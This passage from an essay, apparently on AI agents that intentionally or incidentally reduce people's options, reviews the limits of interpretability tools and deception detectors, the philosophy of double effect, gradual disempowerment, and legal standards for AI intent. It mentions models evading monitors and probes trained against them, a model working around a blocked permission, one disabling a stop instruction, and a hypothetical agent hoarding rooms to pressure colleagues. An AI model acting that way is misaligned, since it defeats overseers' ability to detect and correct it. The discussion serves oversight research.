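None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. More queries did not help either, and the researchers found the same pattern when they studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma.

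The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. In a sample of 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for only three. It hinted at the link for 47 per cent of true claims, but also for 30 per cent of false ones, and most of the information in the hints was already visible in the transcript.

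Interpretability tools were sometimes misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user had not named one, so Gemma copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led to the incorrect prediction that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Similarly, an interpretability tool might produce the descriptions "rooms are scarce" and "reserving six slots" for both booking agents without showing whether the scarcity was a reason for the reservations.

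These tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal or secret and asked investigators to find it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, help explain the contrast. They found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong traces that simple tools can pick up. A tool that detects a planted goal may therefore miss one that developed during ordinary training.

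The negative result is limited because most of the behaviours were simple and the study excluded steering and patching. Karvonen and colleagues note that more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations. Still, they recommend treating causal claims based on reading activations as only "suggestive evidence".

Their warning also applies to statements about what a model believed. For example, Anthropic's tools indicated that Mythos Preview considered its workaround for a blocked permission legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it considered the workaround illegitimate, which nobody can tell from the reading alone. Karvonen and colleagues add that a representation of having deceived someone may be quite different from an intention to deceive. Investigators should therefore look at activations from before Agent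 A books as well as after.

They also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models became much better at this, but a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that a model had special access to its own reasons. Asking Agent A whether it would still book if its colleagues kept their slots may therefore be no more informative than asking another model trained to predict Agent A's behaviour.

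### Why internal evidence is hard to trust

To validate a detector of intended losses, researchers would need examples in which they already knew what the agent intended. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for deception. They compare an AI system to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by being clearly sceptical and seeing whether the dog changes its approach. The same question applies to the model-free version of Agent A.

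If we know what an animal wants, we can often work out what it believes from what it does. This is harder with a language model because we may know neither its goals nor its beliefs. The model may also be playing a role, or the test scenario may have changed what it believes. Researchers can try to give a model a known belief by training it on invented documents, but this doesn't always work, and checking whether it worked again requires finding out what the model believes.

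Developers could train one agent to have Agent A's goal and another to have Agent B's, then use the two as labelled examples to build a detector. But the detector might detect traces of the special training instead of the intention. Researchers could check for this by testing it on agents that acquired similar goals in other ways and had already gone through fixed-outcome experiments.

The intention may also have no single location in the model. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during later training, so it could rarely trace a change in behaviour to changes in particular features. The thought "my colleagues will have fewer options" might involve many features, including ones for scarcity, calendars and other people's wishes. Smith and colleagues also allow that an agent might behave exactly as if it had an intention without any easily accessible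 representation of it.

Edits strong enough to have an effect can also damage the model. Anthropic set its steering strength to a tenth of the typical size of the activations, roughly the most it could use before the output became strange. In *They Infer What You Meant*, raising the steering strength 50% above the most effective level made replies incoherent. Investigators should therefore also test unrelated abilities. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports one such test, in which a model answered 138 of 200 factual questions correctly with steering and 137 without.

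That check is not enough, because steering can change behaviour without impairing other abilities. On one measure in *The Pain Axis*, steering along the direction under study had an effect of 58 percentage points, but steering along a random direction had an effect of 52. If steering away from the colleagues' loss made Agent A less willing to book, the result would mean little until the investigator had shown that equally strong steering along random directions had less effect.

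A plan can also be divided among several models or tools. In the earlier loan experiment, one copy of a model wrote a summary and another made the decision. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether a deception detector should have flagged the first copy, which may only have learned to describe some nationalities more critically. Agent A's work could be split in the same way, with one model reserving the rooms because a second model told it to, and only the second representing what the shortage would achieve. Examining the model that made the bookings would then reveal no intention, so an investigator would have to test the whole system.

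Finally, if developers train a model against a detector, the model may learn to evade it, as the loan model evaded its monitor. A model penalised whenever a probe detected an intention to restrict people's options might learn to represent that intention in a form the probe misses. Anthropic monitored features during Mythos Preview's training and sometimes fixed problems it found that way, but it never used the features as a direct training signal. Fixing problems this way still selects somewhat for models that evade the detector, because developers keep the versions in which it finds nothing wrong.

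## Deciding how much the difference should count

An investigator may need hundreds of reruns to find out whether an agent intended a loss, so it is worth asking how much the answer matters. In the passage that Information Philosopher reproduces, Bratman notes that we can recognise the difference between a means and a side effect without supposing that it can matter much morally.

### Whether intention can make an act wrong

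The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that an agent's intention has no bearing on what the agent may do. In *Self-Defense*, Thomson (1991) imagines a pilot who has orders to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks us whether he may do it. She thinks it would be absurd to reply that it depends on which deaths or damage he would intend, as if he could settle the question by "looking inward". In her other example, Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys what he thinks is poison, but it is actually the only cure for her illness. Thomson holds that he may give it to her because she needs it to live, though he would be gravely at fault for his reason. She concludes that intention affects how much someone is at fault, and that fault does not settle whether the act is allowed.

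T. M. Scanlon agrees and tries to explain why people think otherwise. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he distinguishes using a moral principle beforehand, to decide what to do, from using it afterwards, to criticise how someone decided. Suppose a woman breaks a promise to make money. We can fairly criticise her for treating the money as a good enough reason, but the act was wrong because she had promised. Scanlon thinks terror bombing is similarly wrong whatever the pilot has in mind, because killing civilians is not a military objective that could justify the bombs.

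The booking agents fit this account well. Agent B has six interviews to put in the rooms and Agent A has nothing, so a building manager can refuse Agent A's booking because it lacks a good reason, without having to work out what the agent intends. Scanlon also gives intention a secondary role where people deal with one another on a shared understanding, as patients do with a hospital. Colleagues accept a shared calendar on the understanding that people book rooms to use them, and Agent A's bookings violate that understanding.

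To test whether intention matters by itself, we have to make the two offices alike in every other respect. Moschella, who defends the doctrine of double effect, reports that its critic Steinhoff sees no difference in permissibility once the cases match in this way. Suppose Agent A's manager also has six interviews that day and will hold them in the rooms, but Agent A books the rooms only to leave the colleagues short. As in Alfred's case, there is a good reason for the act, but the agent isn't acting on it. The building manager should let the booking stand, because cancelling it would turn away six candidates to punish a motive. Thomson and Scanlon seem right about this case. But proposing the unpopular meeting time is a separate act, and the building manager can still make Agent A wait to propose it until the colleagues have their slots back.

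Some acts are harder to separate from their aims. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, gives the example of someone who tells your friends a true, embarrassing story about you just to humiliate you. He argues that the aim is part of what the act is, and that anyone who understands it as a humiliation already knows why it was wrong. Cornering a colleague may be such an act.

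FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, answers Thomson differently, arguing that she and others misunderstand how intention enters the doctrine and that distinguishing types of act from particular acts avoids the objection. One could develop this by asking whether there is *some* acceptable reason for the act that does not rely on the harm, even if this agent has a different one. But in the matched offices the interviews are such a reason, so the verdict on the booking would be the same as Scanlon's.

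The automated checks described earlier test what causes what instead of examining the agent's intentions. Thomson rejected that version of the doctrine too. She imagines a pilot who bombs a place containing both a factory and a children's hospital, after which the enemy asks for peace because of the children and not the factory. She doesn't think this shows that he was wrong to drop the bombs. Similarly, Agent B's colleagues might accept an unpopular meeting time because they are short of slots, which pleases Agent B's manager. This benefit came from the colleagues' loss, but it is no reason to cancel the interviews. A checker should therefore object only to losses that the plan relies on, not to every loss that happens to benefit someone.

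### Following the harm and using people

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Thomas Nagel (1979) argues that someone who aims at a harm, even as a means, is guided by it, while someone who only foresees the harm is not. If the harm falls short, the person aiming at it must change what they do to bring it about. Nagel holds that harm should turn us away, so a person guided by it is moving in the wrong direction.

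Agent A has to follow the loss in this way and Agent B does not, as Bratman's account of planning also implied. But following a harm is not always objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a dentist who probes a patient's teeth and asks where it hurts. The dentist follows the pain as closely as Agent A follows the shortage, but this is acceptable because the patient consents to it and benefits from it. Nagel's point therefore seems to require a further condition, such as the lack of consent.

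Quinn's objection to using people is a better candidate, because Agent A treats its colleagues as available for its manager's purposes. Quinn did not make this an absolute ban, but he thought a harm that comes from deliberately involving people needs a larger benefit to justify it than the same harm caused as a side effect. Earlier, the building manager valued the colleagues' shortage at −4, which gave each agent's plan a total of 5. If we multiply the harm by m when it is a means, Agent A's total becomes 9 − 4m, while Agent B's stays at 5. Agent A's plan passes when m is 2 and fails when m is 3, and Quinn's argument does not determine m.

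Thomson doubted that using people is especially bad. In one of her examples, a train is heading for a track worker, who can survive in any of three ways, depending on the version:

- pull another worker out of an alcove and take his place
- force his way into the alcove and crush the other worker
- push the other worker in front of the train to stop it

Only the last of the three uses the other worker, but Thomson thinks they are all equally bad. Someone who crushes a man to get into an alcove behaves as if the man were not there, which is no less disrespectful than using him. The same criticism would apply to Agent B if it took six slots without checking who else needed them.

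In *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Reibetanz (1998) argues that Quinn's reasoning works as a test of character but not of acts. She describes a surgeon who would happily kill one patient for organs that could save five, but refrains because a senior colleague disapproves and he wants a promotion. His view of patients as things to use helps explain his reason for refraining, so if acting from that attitude made an act wrong, it would be wrong for him to leave the patient alone. Similarly, an agent that refrains from restricting its colleagues' options only because it thinks somebody is monitoring it does the right thing, but nobody should trust it to manage their calendar.

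The idea of using people also covers some cases that it shouldn't. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, describe Jack, who lies to get Sam out of a library so that Jack can ask Mary on a date. Sam drives to a coffeehouse and dies in a crash with a drunk driver. Jack used Sam, and Sam died as a result, but Jack did not aim at anything like Sam's death. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp conclude that Quinn's definition must at least require that the agent foresaw the harm.

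It may also miss some serious cases. When a model disables an instruction that would stop it, it is not using anyone, and its plan would go more smoothly without the people there. The philosopher Jonathan Quong distinguishes using people as tools from eliminating them as threats, and thinks this helps explain why we may kill an innocent person who threatens our lives but not a bystander. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) disputes that the distinction is enough to explain this. Treating the removal of an obstacle as the milder offence would be a mistake for losses of options, because people's ability to stop an agent protects their other options and is an obstacle to almost any plan they would want to stop.

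Overall, Thomson and Scanlon have the stronger case on whether a particular act is allowed. Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, also considers Scanlon's approach a workable alternative to the doctrine, but adds that his critique may overlook the doctrine's usefulness in particular dilemmas. For people who design or supervise agents, much of that usefulness is in prediction.

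### Predicting what the agent will do next

According to Lillehammer, Scanlon accepts in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that intentions have "predictive significance", because what someone is trying to do affects what is likely to happen next.

Suppose the building manager wants to help the colleagues and opens more slots. Each agent already holds six.

| Extra slots opened | Left to Agent A's colleagues | Left to Agent B's colleagues |
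| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 |

Six reservations lower Agent A's score by 1 point, and the colleagues' agreement raises it by 10. If each further reservation also took away a sixth of a point, the building manager would have to open 54 more slots before Agent A's plan no longer raised its score. In Agent B's office, every new slot goes to the colleagues. Opening more slots therefore works completely in Agent B's office and not at all in Agent A's, which is a reason to find out what an agent intended even if Scanlon is right about permissibility.

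The agents would also react differently to a ban on reserving more than four slots. Agent B would look for rooms elsewhere, while Agent A would look for another way to pressure its colleagues, perhaps by booking the only projector.

These predictions hold only while the agent's beliefs and goals stay the same. Di Nucci points out that Strategic Bomber, given Terror Bomber's beliefs, would have acted as Terror Bomber did. Agent B has no objection to using its colleagues' shortage of slots. If it learned that colleagues with few slots tend to give up a room when pressed, and its manager added a seventh interview, it might start keeping them short of slots on purpose. If we find that Agent B only foresaw the loss, we have learned about its present plan, but we haven't shown that it cares about anyone's options.

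An indifferent agent can also do at least as much damage as a hostile one. Agent A stops at six slots because leaving two is enough to get the colleagues' agreement. An indifferent agent with eight interviews would take all eight slots. A hostile agent takes as much as its purpose requires, while an indifferent agent takes whatever it can use. A small intended loss should therefore not always get attention before a large foreseen one.

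### How much care a side effect calls for

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Catholic tradition recognises five considerations under the doctrine's *proportionality* condition: how bad the effect is, how far it depends on the act, how close it is to the act, how certain it is, and how strong the duty to prevent it is. People often treat the condition as a single comparison of benefit with harm. The colleagues' loss is certain and immediate and depends entirely on Agent B's bookings, but it is mild.

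Walzer goes further by requiring agents to make some sacrifice to reduce a foreseen harm. Suppose Agent B can send only some of its interviews to the hotel, for a proportional share of the full cost of 3.

| Plan | Agent B's score | Colleagues' slots | Colleagues' loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six interviews in the building | 9 | 2 | 2 bits |
| Four in the building, two in the hotel | 8.3 | 4 | 1 bit |
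| Six in the hotel | 7 | 8 | 0 bits |

Even the first plan does more good than harm on the building manager's figures, so an agent that only compared good with harm would stop there. Under Walzer's requirement, Agent B also has to consider the second plan, which halves the loss but gives up about 0.7 points. Saving the other bit means giving up about 1.3 more points. How far Agent B should go depends on how much the colleagues need the rooms, and the requirement does not set a figure.

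Some precautions take almost no effort. The rules of war quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy require armed forces to take all feasible precautions, to warn civilians of attacks that may affect them when circumstances permit, and, where possible, to move civilians away from targets. In the office example, Agent B could announce the interview dates a week early, let colleagues choose their slots first, and tell them about free rooms on another floor.

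**Reversibility.** A loss that people can undo needs less justification than a permanent one. Agent B can cancel a booking, but it cannot restore a skill that somebody has lost by relying on an assistant. The reversal also has to come in time, because freeing a room five minutes before a meeting doesn't help colleagues who have already cancelled the meeting.

**Consent.** In end-of-life care, a doctor's compassion does not override a patient's own wishes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that consent does not fit naturally into a weighing of benefits and harms. Colleagues who freely lend their rooms for a day have little to complain about, even if they lose 2 bits. If they refuse, a positive total does not by itself entitle Agent B to the rooms. But consent means less when whoever asks for it has already removed the alternatives, so Agent A cannot rely on its colleagues'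 acceptance of the meeting time to justify its choice.

In both offices, the manager benefits and the colleagues bear the loss. This is easier to defend if managers and colleagues take turns than if the same junior colleague gives up a room every week. A weekly figure for the whole office would not show which of these was happening.

Critics of the doctrine of double effect say that only considerations like these justify a harm, and that none of them comes from the doctrine. A designer can accept this, because an agent can give notice, share out losses and ask for consent whether or not the critics are right.

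### Small losses that add up

Judging each plan separately can miss a large total loss. Suppose an organisation lets any agent remove up to a tenth of the options people still have. After ten agents have each removed the maximum, 35 per cent of the original options remain, and after twenty, 12 per cent. No agent has broken the rule, and each may have had a good reason and not intended the loss. To prevent this, the organisation has to measure losses from a baseline set before the first agent acted and limit the total.

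Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make an argument of this kind about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. A person can buy a coffee because other people grow, ship and brew it, and because the buyer can earn money by doing useful work. If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has less reason to represent its citizens.

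This account does not require any AI system to seek power. Firms replace people because their competitors do, and the loss of human influence is a side effect. Kulveit and colleagues also expect losses in one system to spread to others, as companies that profit from replacing people use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Foreseen losses can therefore create actors who benefit from further losses. If a company lobbies to weaken workers' say in automation because they could hinder its plans, it is reducing their options as a means, not as a side effect.

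Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may be unable to stop the process even if they notice it, because the systems they would use to resist, such as the state, would be under the same pressures. They distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. People who are only relatively disempowered might have more options than today, so a smaller share is not necessarily a loss in the sense used here, but it is one if their remaining options depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the rest. The argument also relies on institutions failing to adapt, and widespread ownership of AI companies or a guaranteed income could preserve some human influence. Kulveit and colleagues consider such measures but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping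 the process.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, locate the problem in individual assistants. They argue that an "intent-aligned" system, one that does what its users intend, is not safe enough, because AI can change what users intend, and people are easier to satisfy when they want fewer and more predictable things. In their simulations, an AI recommends actions to simulated people who learn from the results. They report that the AI can change people's values drastically even when its influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They conclude that developers should make preserving people's agency a separate objective.

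They say the loss can arise without any AI system intending it. The fixed-outcome test may give a different result. An assistant might score better because its user has become easier to predict. If it would stop narrowing the user's choices once those choices were certain to narrow anyway, the narrowing is a means to the better score.

One objection is that many people intend to keep their options open, so an assistant that did what they intended would preserve those options. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this and answer that a requirement left implicit gets too little protection. This is plausible if the assistant can influence the intention it is supposed to follow. A more serious difficulty is that people can become more predictable without losing any options, so researchers would need to measure what people could still do as well as what they usually choose. Mitelut and colleagues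 also list the amount of computation needed to calculate everyone's future agency as a limitation of their proposal.

### Judging agents by outward standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that the law avoid investigating AI intentions. Many laws make liability depend on intent. They argue that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so these laws might leave nobody liable for what an agent does. They recommend two approaches that courts already use with people and companies. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use it, whatever went on inside the program.

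Ayres and Balkin's main argument concerns why the law considers a person's actual state of mind at all. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the defendant understood the threatening nature of what they wrote. The Court wanted to avoid deterring lawful speech. An AI program has no such liberty to protect, so they see no reason to give it the same benefit. They add that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

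The presumption, like oblique intent, treats the two booking agents alike, but a standard of reasonable care can distinguish them. A reasonable manager would reserve rooms for six interviews but would not let an agent reserve six rooms that nobody would use. Under this standard, as in Scanlon's account, Agent A's booking is wrong because the rooms are empty.

This works well for deciding who should compensate the colleagues. It is less useful where a law treats the same outward act differently depending on its purpose, or where someone has to repair the agent. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) cites experiments in which agents persist in goals and develop their own strategies. It proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan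 and colleagues, 2025) calls for developers to design agents that obey human laws themselves. An agent that had to obey a law against buying up supplies to starve a competitor would need some way to represent its own purpose.

The two views are compatible if courts treat the presumption as a starting point. The company that runs an agent usually has its logs and can rerun it, while the people who lost options have no access to the logs or the agent. Courts could fairly presume that the agent intended a foreseeable loss and let the company use fixed-outcome tests to show otherwise. Even if the company succeeded, it would still owe reasonable care.

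### Matching the response to the loss

**An intended loss** calls for changing what the agent has to gain. The operator should suspend the agent's control over the shared resource, retrain it so that it gets no credit for what the loss achieves, and check whether it uses similar pressure elsewhere. Opening more slots before taking these steps would waste them. The operator should also undo what the agent gained through the loss. Agent A's colleagues need their rooms back and another chance to refuse the meeting time.

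Some intended losses are legitimate, such as locking a thief out of an account. People should authorise these in advance, stating whose options the agent may reduce and why, rather than let the agent decide on exceptions as it works. The philosopher Holton argues that people can resist corrupted judgement in the heat of the moment by forming firm moral resolutions beforehand. The case for firm rules is at least as good for agents, because every invalid argument investigators found in Mythos 5's reasoning about the maintainer supported continuing its attack.

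For **a foreseen loss**, the operator should limit how much is lost. Extra capacity, early notice, a cap on the total and a penalty for each lost option can work, because the agent has no reason to undo them. The operator should also check whether the agent passed over a considerate alternative, such as the hotel. If the loss is severe or permanent, the operator should stop the plan immediately, as with an intended loss.

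**If the building manager can't tell from the evidence whether the agent intended the loss or only foresaw it**, the manager can choose a response by its expected results. Let q be the probability that the agent intended the loss. Suppose giving the colleagues two more slots is worth 4, and there are two ways to do it.

- **Open two slots**, at a cost of 1. An agent that intended the loss takes them, so the expected gain is 4(1 − q) − 1.
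- **Limit the agent to four slots.** This works on either agent, but if the interviews are real, moving two of them at short notice costs 2. The expected gain is 4 − 2(1 − q).

The limit is better once q exceeds one in six, so the building manager can justify it on a suspicion well short of proof. The limit is a restriction, not a penalty, and Agent B's manager can ask for an exception by showing the interview schedule.

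Opening the slots also tests the agent, an advantage the calculation leaves out. If the agent takes both new slots without new interviews to put in them, the building manager has good evidence of what it wants and can impose the limit the following week. But the limit should come first if the colleagues could not recover from a week with two slots.
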